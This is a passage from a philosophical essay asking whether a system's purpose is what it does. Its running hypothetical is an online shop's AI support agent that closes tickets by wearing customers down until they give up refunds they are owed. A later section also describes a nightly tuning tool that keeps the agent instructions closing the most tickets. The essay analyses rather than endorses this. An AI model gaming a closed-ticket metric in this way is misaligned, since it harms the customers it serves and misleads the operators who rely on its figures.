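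The rule also leaves the boundary of the system to the observer. In his introduction to *The Heart of Enterprise*, Beer concedes that a definition of "system" proves elusive and suggests treating the word as a tool with known shortcomings. Jose goes further and describes a system as a set of variables that an observer selects in order to make sense of the world. For the shop, the choice of boundary changes the answer, if we assume that every customer who did not give up received the refund:

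| System in focus | What it does in month 4 | A purpose one could impute |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Closes tickets, whether or not the customer has the money | Closing tickets |
| The shop, including its managers | Pays 9,100 refunds, keeps $36,000 that it owes, and leaves the agent as it is | Handling complaints cheaply |
| The shop and its customers | Shifts $36,000 from customers who give up to the shop | Making the least persistent customers pay for cheap support |

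The managers' inaction is visible only if the system is defined to include them. Someone who studies the agent alone will find a pattern of behaviour but no one tolerating it, because the agent cannot decide to leave itself unchanged.

Finally, the rule does not determine which effect is the purpose. Even in month 4, the shop pays 91 percent of the refunds it owes, so it does not constantly fail to pay them. An observer who calls the lost 9 percent its purpose has chosen the minority of cases, perhaps because those cases do the harm. Beer would leave that choice to the observer. Alexander's objection about New York's buses depends on this gap. The buses emit carbon dioxide as reliably as they carry passengers, and Beer's rule alone gives no reason to call only one of these effects the purpose.

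## The view that a foreseen side effect is not a purpose

Alexander's objection about New York's buses is one of several in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does*, the first of his two 2025 essays on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that Beer's rule, applied literally, leads to obviously false conclusions: that a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients, that the Ukrainian army exists to get stuck in a years-long stalemate with Russia, and that the bus system exists to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide.

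The hospital tries to cure everyone and falls short because cancer is hard to cure, and the army tries to win and falls short because its opponent is trying to win too. The buses do what the city wants but also something it doesn't want. The online shop's lost refunds are a shortfall if the shop was trying to pay everyone, and a side effect if it was trying to provide cheap support.

### Picking the worst effect

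Alexander also objects to how people use the slogan. He says nobody uses it to prove that airlines exist to fly people to places. When he searched for it on X, most posts only praised it. Those that gave an example almost always took a system's worst result and claimed that evil people had wanted it.

This method can produce opposite conclusions about the same system, as an exchange in the second essay on Astral Codex Ten shows. A reader called Kay suggests that American courts and prisons, which keep locking up too many people, may be working as intended for somebody. In one of the posts from X, someone had complained that the courts let criminals off too lightly, and concluded that the courts' purpose was to get people raped and murdered.

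Alexander sorts explanations of failure into three kinds. On the *naive* view, a failing system is always pursuing its stated aim as well as it can. On the *paranoid* view, it fails because the people at the top want it to. On the *balanced* view, failure usually has several causes, such as a hard problem or a special interest, and nobody can tell which without looking closely. He thinks hardly anyone is naive any more, so in practice the slogan pushes people from the balanced view to the paranoid one. His evidence is mostly his own reading of posts on X, where people may use the slogan angrily more often than managers or engineers do.

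### What his readers replied

One reader, Charles Lehman, defends only Beer's remark about purposes that a system constantly fails to fulfil. Alexander answers with the example of Iran's intelligence agency, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. If we know that the agency is trying to stop them, we can predict that it will question staff and intercept messages, but without that hypothesis we have no reason to expect espionage rather than some unrelated activity.

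Commenters on Astral Codex Ten challenged this example. One argued that if the state keeps paying for an agency that fails, the money must serve some other purpose. Another thought that assuming the agency mainly suppresses dissent and employs loyalists might better predict its behaviour. A third compared the agency to a cat that occasionally catches a mouse while holes appear in every bag of rice, and suggested that an owner who keeps feeding such a cat generously presumably wants a pet.

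Alexander is right that an organisation's stated aim helps to predict what it will attempt, but what it will neglect is often easier to predict from its record. The shop's aim of settling complaints explains why most customers get their money, but the five months without a fix better predict how the managers would treat the next fault that saves them money.

Rob's argument about tacit acceptance is the reply that bears most directly on toleration. Rob has in mind Beer's consulting clients, who would defend a failing system by repeating what it was for. This often worked because most people are bad at separating intent from outcome. Rob argues that once the clients know the outcomes, they can no longer appeal to some other purpose.

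Another reader, Ersatz, similarly argues that if those responsible weighed a system's side effects and still thought it worthwhile, the side effects are as much a part of its purpose as the benefits. Alexander replies that this dilutes the word "purpose" into incoherence. He imagines a government department that exists to emit as much carbon dioxide as possible, and people who sometimes ride motorcycles along its pipes. Both this department and a bus system emit carbon dioxide and move people, but they clearly differ, and the natural way to state the difference is to say what each is aimed at.

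This answer also works against Rob on the question of purpose. The city does not run buses in order to emit carbon dioxide, however long it has known about the exhaust. But Rob is right that the city has accepted the emissions. Accepting a result is an action, and others can reasonably ask the city to justify it, for example by explaining why it hasn't bought cleaner buses.

Tom J, a reader, defends the black-box method by arguing that an outsider cannot tell whether anyone intended a behaviour. Alexander answers that outsiders often can. When President Biden banned the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, a strict black-box analyst would have had to consider whether he wanted to protect China from inferior products. Other observers could rule this out from his stated goals, the lobbying beforehand and what policymakers were writing. An investigator at the shop could likewise read the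 managers' e-mails, but a customer can't, so Beer's method may still be the best one available to her.

Alexander concedes that "purpose" can make sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it. An emergent pattern in an AI system is a mixed case, because nobody designed the pattern, but a person can usually switch it off.

### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have long debated whether people are responsible in the same way for what they aim at and for what they merely expect. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

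The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes four conditions from Joseph Mangan, who wrote in 1949. A person may perform an action with a good and a bad effect if:

1. the action in itself is good or at least neutral;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

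Many accounts also require the person to try to reduce the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that this includes accepting some extra risk or giving up some of the benefit.

The doctrine therefore doesn't excuse every harm that someone foresees but doesn't intend. A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain even if she expects it to shorten his life. She may not give a lethal dose to relieve the pain of kidney stones, even though she wouldn't intend that patient's death either.

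The shop fails the fourth condition even if nobody there wanted customers to lose refunds. The fix would cost less than the additional refunds customers lose in a month, so saving that money is not a serious enough reason to let the losses continue. The shop also does nothing to reduce the harm, though it could have reminded customers who stopped replying. Alexander could be right that the lost refunds were never the agent's purpose, but the shop would still have acted wrongly.

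### The pump and the bombers

The second and third conditions require a way to tell a means from a side effect. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe suggests asking people why they are doing what they are doing. Her example is a man who pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside. He would say that he is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison them. Each answer gives the purpose of a step, so he intends every step.

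Anscombe then changes the story so that pumping is the man's ordinary job. He learns of the poison but carries on because he wants his pay. He knows that he is poisoning the household, but this is not part of his reason for pumping, since he would earn the same for pumping clean water. Anscombe concludes that he does not poison them intentionally, though this does not make him innocent.

She also warned against abusing this distinction. In *War and Murder* (1961), she ridicules the idea that people can choose their intentions by making a little speech to themselves. Her example is a servant who holds the ladder for his criminal master and tells himself he is only keeping his job. Unlike the man at the pump, the servant keeps his job by helping with the crime. A manager who uses the lost refunds to reach a savings target is in the servant's position.

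The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. On his account, a person who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. She rules out other plans that would conflict with it, and she keeps track of the result and adjusts her efforts if it becomes less likely. A side effect that she merely expects does not lead her to do any of these things.

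Bratman illustrates the difference with two pilots, whom Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces back to Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Terror Bomber wants to kill the children in a school in order to frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber wants to destroy a munitions factory next to the school and knows that the explosion will kill the children. Both expect the same deaths, but their plans differ:

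| Mark of intention | Terror Bomber | Strategic Bomber | A manager who intends the lost refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a problem | Works out how to kill the children | Works out how to destroy the factory | Works out how to make customers give up |
| Rules out conflicting plans | Rejects a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school | Can order the troop movement | Rejects a reminder e-mail because it would bring customers back |
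| Guides effort | Changes his target if the children move | Still bombs the factory if the children move | Watches the number of lost refunds and acts if it falls |

### The refund operator in months 1, 4 and 9

In month 1, nothing in the example suggests that anyone intended the lost refunds. The shop had set itself the problem of closing tickets, and 300 customers gave up along the way. Minutes of a planning meeting could change this verdict if they showed that a manager had rejected a proposal to send reminders to silent customers because more of them would then claim their money. In that case, the second mark would be present before launch.

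By month 4, the manager has seen that 900 customers gave up. She does not need to work out how to make this happen, because it is already happening, so the first mark is missing whether she wants the result or not. An investigator would have to rely on the other two. Suppose an engineer offered the fix and the manager declined. The lost refunds look like a side effect of her priorities if she said the engineers were busy with a security problem, but like a means if she said the shop could not afford to lose the 24,000 dollars a month. If the number fell to 700 by itself and she asked the team to find out how to restore it, the third mark would show that the lost refunds were a means.

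The example contains no such evidence, so Bratman's marks give no reason to say that the operator intended the pattern in month 4. But they don't rule it out either. The marks are most informative when circumstances change or someone proposes an alternative, and an operator who likes a stable pattern can keep it by doing nothing.

In month 9, the shop changes the agent. A manager who still intended the refunds to be lost would have had a reason to block the change, so she had probably either given up that intention by then or never had it. The change is weaker evidence of what she intended in months 4 to 8. If the shop made it a week after meeting its annual savings target, the timing would strengthen the suspicion that it had waited because of the savings.

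### Deciding once and deciding every month

Bratman's pilots each make one decision about one raid. The shop's manager gets a new figure every month, so she is more like a pilot who flies the same mission repeatedly and sees each time that the school is still in use.

People can reasonably stick to a decision without reconsidering it each time. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Metapsychology's review of a later book by Bratman, forming an intention means adopting a way of acting in the future, which helps people coordinate what they do over time. A manager who decides in month 4 to finish a security repair before dealing with the agent need not reopen the question every morning. But her decision explains why she leaves the agent alone only while the reason for it holds. If the engineers finish the repair in month 5 and she still does nothing about the agent, "we were busy"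 is no longer the explanation.

Repetition alone does not turn a side effect into an aim. Anscombe's man at the pump could work there for a year without ever aiming to poison anyone. But his conduct becomes harder to justify, since each day gives him another chance to stop or warn the household. For the same reason, the shop's failure to reduce the harm is worse in month 8 than in month 4.

The manager's intention can also change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the savings surprise her in month 4, and in month 6 she includes them in the budget for the rest of the year. She now relies on the lost refunds to balance that budget, and a fix would conflict with her plan, so she meets Bratman's second mark. An investigator should therefore look at budgets and targets written after the behaviour was first noticed, as well as at the original design.

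### How close a harm can be to the means

People can make almost any harm look like a side effect by describing their aim narrowly enough. In Bennett's version of the terror bombing case, the pilot claims that he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war is over, and that their actual deaths are therefore a side effect. Most people find this absurd, but it is hard to say how close a harm must be to the means before it can no longer be called a side effect. Philosophers call this the *problem of closeness*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

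Two obvious tests for whether someone intends a harm give wrong results. Under the first, the harm is intended if the aim could not conceivably succeed without it. Terror Bomber would then not intend the deaths he causes, since people can conceivably seem dead while they are alive. Under the second, the harm is intended if the person had no available way to achieve the aim without it. Strategic Bomber would then intend the harm to the school, because he cannot destroy the factory without it.

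A manager at the shop might say that she wanted to keep the $36,000 in the shop's account but never wanted customers to go without it. This excuse fails under either test, because the shop keeping money it owes customers is the same fact as the customers not having it. If she says instead that she only wanted tickets closed, her denial that she wanted customers to go without the money makes sense, since most tickets close after the customer has been paid.

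The American philosopher Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by asking whether the person deliberately involves the victims because their involvement serves her purpose, whether or not the harm itself does. On this approach, a manager who relies on silent customers to reach her target for closed tickets is using them, even if she gains nothing from the unpaid refunds. Quinn thought such conduct could be justified, but that it required a greater benefit than a mere side effect would.

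Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, doubts that the example of the two pilots supports the doctrine. He argues that it leaves out too much about their circumstances and states of mind. If the pilots differ in these ways, those differences might explain why terror bombing seems worse. The same caution applies to the shop example, because a manager who wants customers to lose refunds is also more likely to resist complaints and hide the figures, which would be wrong in itself.

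### Whether the intention matters

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that people's intentions usually determine what they may do. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he distinguishes whether an action is permissible from what it shows about the person's attitude to others. A commander deciding whether to allow a raid needs to know what the bombs will destroy and whom they will kill. The pilot's private reasons would not normally change whether the raid is permissible, though they would affect what others think of him. Scanlon allows that intentions can matter indirectly, because they help to predict what a person will do next.

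On this view, whether the shop may leave its agent unchanged depends on how many customers are harmed, how much they lose and what the fix costs. The manager's motive affects how much customers should resent her and whether they should trust her with the next agent. This does not refute Alexander, whose claim is about what a purpose is. But proving that a company never wanted the harm does not settle whether it should have acted.

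Many people nevertheless treat means and side effects differently. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated two experiments about runaway trains. In the first, 71 percent of participants accepted diverting a train so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17 percent accepted pushing a man in front of it to save the five. But pushing someone also differs physically from diverting a train. In the second experiment, a bystander throws a switch in both stories, and the victim's body stops the train in only one of them. In that story 53 percent accepted the bystander's action, compared with 64 percent in the other. Whether a death is a means seems to matter to people, but much less than the first experiment suggests.

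### What people call intentional

Critics of the side-effect view can point to evidence that ordinary speakers don't follow it. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one story the programme will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The company starts the programme, which has the predicted effect.

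Most participants who read about harm (82 percent) said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read about help said that he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. The corresponding figures were 77 and 30 percent. Across both experiments, participants rated blame for harm at 4.8 out of 6 on average, and praise for help at only 1.4.

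The main finding has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an online record of replications, lists two successful ones, one of which, *Many Labs 2*, found a somewhat larger effect. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5 percent considered the harm intentional, while 7.5 percent considered the help intentional. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among people in managerial positions, so the result does not just reflect non-managers' resentment of bosses.

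Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tested 416 Iranian students with 16 new stories and did not find Knobe's pattern in any of them. With only 26 students per story, the study is weak evidence against the effect in general, but it is a reason not to assume that the effect appears in every culture and situation.

Some researchers think the answers show that the ordinary concept of intentional action includes a moral judgement. Others think that people call the harm intentional because a "no" would sound like an excuse for the chairman. Lindauer and Southwood tested the second explanation in 2021 by asking participants whether they agreed that the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and that he deserved blame. Participants tended to agree, which suggested that they had only wanted a way to condemn him.

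Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had accepted the whole statement for the sake of the part about blame. They asked 67 participants to rank four statements that covered every combination of intention and responsibility. About 52 percent ranked first the statement that the chairman had acted intentionally and was to blame, while 21 percent preferred the one that blamed him but denied the intention. In a further study with 250 people, showing participants one statement rather than all four made no significant difference. These results count against the idea that people were only looking for a way to express blame. But they cannot rule out that disapproval distorts what people sincerely believe about the chairman's mind.

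The dispute affects how much weight an investigator should give to public reactions. If disapproval biases people's judgement, someone who hears about the 900 lost refunds will tend to see intention where there was only neglect. If the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral, the same person is not mistaken when she says the shop acted intentionally, but she tells the investigator little about what the manager was trying to achieve.

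Neither result would show that the harm was the chairman's purpose. As Knobe notes, Bratman's theory allows that people sometimes bring about side effects intentionally. A runner who knows that a race will wear down her shoes may wear them down intentionally, but she does not run in order to wear them down. The surveys asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", whereas Alexander's claim is about what a system is for. The chairman would have earned the same profit if the environment had escaped unharmed, but the shop saved its 24,000 dollars a month only because the customers did not receive their refunds. The customers' loss is therefore harder to call a side effect than the harm in Knobe's story.

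## The view that a pattern's purpose lies in why it is kept

A third view is that an unplanned pattern gets its purpose from the reason someone keeps it. The online shop may have left its agent alone because of the 24,000 dollars a month. If so, the lost refunds now have a purpose on this view, although nobody planned them.

Suppose a tree seeds itself beside a kitchen window. The owner means to pull it out, but one summer she notices that it keeps the kitchen cool, so she leaves it. Nobody planted the tree for shade, yet it is now reasonable to say that shade is its purpose. It would not be reasonable if she had left the tree only because she dislikes gardening.

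This position lies between Beer's and Alexander's. The exhaust from New York's buses is not a purpose, because the city gains nothing from it, but the lost refunds may be one, because the shop gains from them.

### Being there because of an effect

Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain the functions of organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. It does both regularly, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula that separates the two. The function of X is Z if:

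1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there.

Pumping blood and thumping both result from the heart's being there, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and regards much of the later literature as a refinement of it.

Wright was cautious about accidents that turn out to be useful. He considered a ripple that appears in a conveyor belt by chance and sorts the goods. The ripple did not get there because of what it does, so he counted it only as a derivative case. Still, he thought that someone who can justify leaving the ripple because it sorts could, in the right circumstances, have justified building it in. The tree and the lost refunds are like the ripple, because their effects can explain why they are still there but not how they began.

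### Purposes that depend on history

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defines an item's function by its history. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function and exists partly because they performed it. An item can also inherit a function from whatever produced it. Her definition covers organs, learned behaviours, customs, words and tools. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a version for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it.

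A historical account of purpose fits the shop because the pattern repeats. In month 4 the extra lost refunds save the shop 24,000 dollars. If the manager leaves the agent alone for that reason, the losses in month 5 happen partly because the losses in month 4 saved money. The losses in month 4 have no such history, so the pattern would gain its purpose only after the manager had seen the savings.

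If drifting molecules happened to form an exact double of you, its heart would pump, but under Millikan's definition pumping would not be its proper function, because the heart would have the wrong history. Millikan accepts this strange consequence. Similarly, if a second shop lost the same 900 refunds a month, but its pattern had begun last week and nobody had seen it, only the first shop's pattern could have a purpose of this kind. The two logs for that month could still match line by line, so an observer who used Beer's black-box method on them could not tell the shops apart.

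Millikan also disagrees with Beer in holding that a thing can fail at its purpose and still have it. A broken can opener is still for opening cans, and a mating display is still for attracting a mate even if most displays fail. The shop installed its agent to settle complaints, so that can be the agent's purpose even if the agent is defective when it wears a customer down. If the manager then keeps the defect for the money, the defect has a purpose too, which conflicts with the agent's original one.

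### Functions without a reason for being there

The philosopher Robert Cummins rejected the starting point of this approach. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that what a heart does explains how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen, but cannot explain why animals have hearts. On his account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of the larger system, just as each worker on an assembly line contributes one task to the finished product.

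The function therefore depends on which ability someone wants to explain. The lost refunds have a function in an explanation of how the shop runs its support so cheaply, but not in an explanation of how it settles complaints. This would be true even if nobody at the shop had noticed them. Cummins' account can help an accountant see where the shop's money comes from, but it doesn't explain why the manager left the agent alone. Millikan makes a similar point about clouds, which have a function in Cummins' sense because they produce rain in the water cycle, but have no purpose.

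Cummins allows one exception. If someone deliberately put a thing in place, its function can explain why it is there, because the function was that person's reason for putting it there. Even then, he notes, the cause is at most the designer's belief that the thing will work. He imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and has been used by local people as a sundial for centuries. The stone's function may be to tell the time, but that does not explain how it got there.

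If the villagers had once planned to clear the ruin but left the stone because they could tell the time by it, its usefulness would explain why it was *still* there, but only because they believed it was useful. Likewise, in the shop, the savings can be the manager's reason for leaving the agent alone only if she believes they exist.

### Functions of institutions

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton wanted his colleagues to stop confusing what people intend with what their actions do. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, Merton (1957) calls a consequence a *manifest* function if it helps a group or institution to adapt and people intended it. A *latent* function also helps the group or institution to adapt, but nobody intended or recognised it. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not produce rain, but it regularly brings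 scattered members of the group together and may strengthen their sense of unity.

Before anyone reads the dashboard, the shop's additional savings are a latent function of the agent. Once the manager has seen them, they are recognised, but she may still not intend them. Tolerated behaviour that is recognised but unintended fits neither of Merton's two definitions. Merton quotes an earlier sociologist, W. G. Sumner, who observed that people notice the effects of their customs only after a long time and appreciate them later still. A company could go through the same stages with an AI system, first overlooking a benefit, then noticing it, and finally relying on it.

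Merton warns against explaining a puzzling practice as "mere inertia", which he considers name-calling rather than analysis. But a practice can have a benefit that does not explain why people continue it. The Hopi, for example, might keep holding rain ceremonies because they value the gathering, or simply because they want rain.

### Traits that come with something else

The American evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) give the opposite warning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. They criticise colleagues who divide an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each. The title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where splendid mosaics cover the spandrels, the spaces between the arches under the dome. Any dome built on arches leaves such spaces, though a visitor might think the builders made them to hold the mosaics. Their alternative,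 as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia summarises it, is that limits on how organisms can develop and evolve play a central role in explaining their traits.

An AI system can have spandrels too. Suppose a developer trains a model to be polite, and as a by-product it apologises too often. A shop that keeps the model for its politeness also keeps the apologies, but not because of anything the apologies do. The lost refunds would be similar if the shop could stop them only by switching off an agent it needed for everything else. But a 20,000-dollar fix would stop them and leave the rest of the agent in place, so the shop can't excuse them as an unavoidable by-product.

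### The retention test

These theories suggest three conditions under which a pattern serves an operator's purpose:

1. The operator knew of the pattern and of the benefit it brought.
2. The operator could have removed the pattern at a bearable cost.
3. The operator would have removed it if it had not brought that benefit.

Applying the theories to AI operators extends them, because natural selection works through some variants leaving more copies than others, and a manager who does nothing makes no copies. The extension has a precedent in the work of the French philosopher Edmond Goblot, who held in the early twentieth century that functions are selected effects. According to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Goblot counted both intelligent design and natural selection as "selection". Someone who considers removing a pattern and decides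 to keep it is selecting in much the same sense.

Two variants of the refund example show how the conditions work. In the first, the agent makes duplicate payments to 600 customers each month, which costs the shop 24,000 dollars a month. The shop pays 20,000 dollars to fix the fault within a week. In the second, the agent has started ending its messages with "Warm wishes". Nobody asked for this, it has no measurable effect, and nobody minds.

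| | Lost refunds | Double payments | "Warm wishes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the shop | Gains $24,000 a month | Loses $24,000 a month | None |
| Did it know of a benefit? | Yes, if someone worked out the savings in month 4 | There was none | There was none |
| Could it remove the pattern? | Yes, for $20,000 | Yes, and it did | Yes, with a line in the system prompt |
| Would it have done so without the benefit? | Unknown | It did so | No |
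| Result | A purpose, if all three conditions hold | A fault | Tolerated, but without a purpose |

The first two columns make the shop look bad, since it took less than a week to act when it was losing money and five months when its customers were. But they don't show whether the third condition is met, because that depends on what the shop would have done if it had neither gained nor lost.

A fix that took effect at the start of month 5 would have cost the shop 20,000 dollars for the work and another 96,000 dollars in lost savings by the end of month 8. Without those savings at stake, the fix would have cost only the 20,000 dollars. So the investigator needs to know whether the shop would have spent that much to protect customers from a loss that did not affect its own accounts.

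A shop that never spends money on its customers' problems would have ignored its lost refunds even if doing so had not saved it money, so they would fail the retention test. A more careless operator can therefore get a better result than one that usually looks after its customers but made an exception for the money. This is a serious weakness if anyone uses the test to measure blame, but not if they use it only to find out what the pattern is for.

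### Showing what the shop would have done

Nobody can observe what the shop would have done without the savings. A similar difficulty arises on Astral Codex Ten, where a reader suspects a government of deliberately raising house prices to benefit property owners. Scott Alexander lists five other causes of high prices in his own country, including environmental protection, opposition to gentrification and residents who want their suburb left unchanged. He doubts that the owners' wish for higher prices is the main cause. Permission to build more homes on a plot usually raises the land's value, so owners who cared most about prices should support it, but many people oppose it.

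His argument suggests examining the third condition by looking for a case in which the benefit disappears and everything else stays the same. Suppose a new law in month 6 requires the shop to hand unclaimed refunds to the state. If the shop fixes the agent the following week, the savings probably caused the delay. If it still waits until month 9, they probably did not. A quick fix might also have happened because the law drew the manager's attention to the refunds, so the investigator should check whether other refund problems received the same sudden attention.

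Internal records of the manager's reasons for putting off the fix, if there are any, are more direct evidence.

### Companies without a single mind

A company's knowledge and motives are spread across many people. At the shop, the support team may know that customers are giving up while only the finance team knows how much this saves. A reader called Breb argues on Astral Codex Ten that asking who benefits works for a single action by one person, but not for hundreds of people cooperating imperfectly over a long period.

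This objection is strong when the two teams never exchange figures, because then nobody meets the first condition. But a company can select a pattern without any one person wanting it. Suppose the shop ranks proposed fixes by how much each would add to its monthly profit, and the engineers work from the top of the list. An analyst correctly enters minus 24,000 dollars for the refund fix, which puts it at the bottom. Without the savings, the fix would rank above every proposal that loses money and might be done much sooner. If it would be, the savings kept the pattern in place through a rule that people at the shop had chosen.

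An investigator can find this out from the list, the rule behind it, and the names of the people who received both figures. The same documents would show who had the authority to move the fix up the list.

### When software does the selecting

Software can also keep a pattern that no human has seen. Suppose the shop uses a tool that tries several versions of the agent's instructions each night and keeps the one that closes the most tickets. One version closes the most because it makes more customers give up, so the tool keeps it. This is the same feedback loop as before, except that no one at the shop reads the results.

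The tool kept the pattern because it closed tickets, so on a broad reading of the selected-effects theory, the pattern has a function in the tool's process. But the operator did not know about the pattern, so it fails the first condition of the retention test. The shop can still be at fault for not checking the tool, depending on what was foreseeable.

The tool's logs would show which versions it rejected and by what score. Records of who opened its reports matter just as much, because the verdict on the pattern's purpose can change once a person learns of the pattern and its benefit and lets the tool keep running.

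### Telling inertia from choice

People often leave things alone for reasons unrelated to the results. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the example of a student who writes every paper the night before and gets terrible grades. He thinks the usual explanation is that people give too much weight to the near future. He finds this simpler than the explanation self-help writers may give, that the student secretly wants to fail, perhaps to defy a strict father. A manager can likewise put off a dull repair every month, or gradually get used to a bad figure, without caring about the money saved by leaving the problem alone.

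The best evidence of why the shop left the refund fault in place is how it treated comparable faults. Suppose that between months 4 and 8 its engineers knew of twenty other faults that harmed customers, cost about 20,000 dollars each to fix, and made no difference to the shop's income. If they fixed eighteen of them within a month, a general habit of delay does not explain why they left the refund fault for five months. If they left most of the others that long too, inertia is the better explanation, and the savings were probably just a welcome side effect.

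## The view that every AI behaviour traces back to design choices

The retention test depends on what an operator would have done in circumstances that never arose, whereas Hilbert starts from decisions that people did make. In an October 2026 PNAS article, he argues that machine learning always begins with an objective that people chose, and that more human choices follow in training, deployment, use and oversight. On this view, every pattern in an AI system has a human origin, even if it surprises everyone involved.

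Hilbert checks this starting point against the main kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples and set the penalty for wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, they define the reward. In unsupervised learning, a researcher still decides what the program should optimise, even though nobody labels the examples. Hilbert compares this to an employee who is still following orders when the boss sets targets rather than methods.

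One of his examples shows how such a choice can produce a pattern nobody wanted. American health systems used an algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers had it predict healthcare costs instead of health needs, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same access.

### Five layers and four grades

Hilbert numbers his layers from 0 to 4. At Layer 0, investors and developers choose the objective. At Layer 1, the developer picks the training data and shapes the model's behaviour through feedback. At Layer 2, the company that deploys the system writes its instructions, selects its audience and decides whether to add safeguards. At Layer 3, users enter prompts. At Layer 4, Hilbert gives users and operators a continuing duty to monitor the system and correct it when it shows signs of failure.

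People at every layer bear some responsibility, but not equally. Hilbert takes his grades from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. *Purpose* means that a person intended the result, and *knowledge* that she foresaw it as practically certain. She is *reckless* if she consciously disregards a serious risk, and *negligent* if she overlooks a foreseeable one. For the online shop's lost refunds, the grades might come out like this:

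| Layer | Choice | Who made it | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: objective | Reward closed tickets | The shop's managers | Negligence, if they should have asked why tickets close |
| 1: training | Build the model; tune it on that reward | The developer; the shop's engineers | Probably none for the developer; perhaps negligence for the engineers |
| 2: deployment | Count silence as closure | The shop | Negligence, or recklessness if someone had warned of the risk |
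| 3: use | Stop replying | Customers | None |
| 4: oversight | Leave the agent alone in months 4 to 8 | The manager who saw the dashboard | Knowledge, or purpose if she relied on the losses to save money |

### Choosing the odds without choosing the throw

In Hilbert's example, the maker of a six-sided die sets the odds but does not determine the result of each throw. Hilbert adds a version in which harm follows only if the same number comes up five times in a row, which he gives a 0.01 percent chance. He thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to whoever uses the die.

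The chance that a fair die lands on one particular number five times in a row is (1/6)⁵, or about 0.013 percent. The maker does not choose any of these streaks and cannot say when one will happen. But if people roll the die five times on a million separate occasions, she can expect her product to cause about 129 of them.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert calculates that this amounts to 630,000 of its 900 million weekly users. A company can therefore anticipate a large number of risky conversations without foreseeing any particular one, although the figure is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed.

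"Nobody chose the throw" excuses a single bad answer much better than it excuses a pattern, because a pattern reflects the odds. But the comparison with dice overstates how much developers can foresee. Anyone can work out the odds of a fair die, whereas a developer who has shaped a language model's odds still has to discover them by testing the model or watching it in use. The shop, for example, learned its agent's odds only from the dashboard.

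Hilbert declares that he has given expert testimony in ongoing litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents thousands of people in such cases. His article is a Perspective, which argues for a position. These are reasons to check how he reads his evidence, though they don't make his argument wrong. He cites a child-safety benchmark on which models' scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from a worst of 0 percent for Grok 4 to a best of 90 percent for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and concludes that the differences are "commercial business choices". The scores show that developers can do much better than the worst result. But OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 fell to 77 percent, and the scores can't show that anyone chose the drop, which may have been an unplanned side effect of some other change.

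### Three other routes to a similar conclusion

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by denying that AI systems act at all. Rehak argues that acting requires an intention of one's own and a conscious decision, whereas people set an AI system's goals from outside. ChatGPT's answers vary because developers deliberately built in randomness. He concludes that outcomes are mainly the result of design decisions, "including random factors or errors". He adds that manufacturers and operators adjust systems that fail to fulfil their purposes, which shows that the systems are tools. The shop's agent is also a tool in this sense, but its operator did not adjust it for five months.

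Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that describing AI in human terms can make developers and the organisations that deploy it seem less in control than they are.

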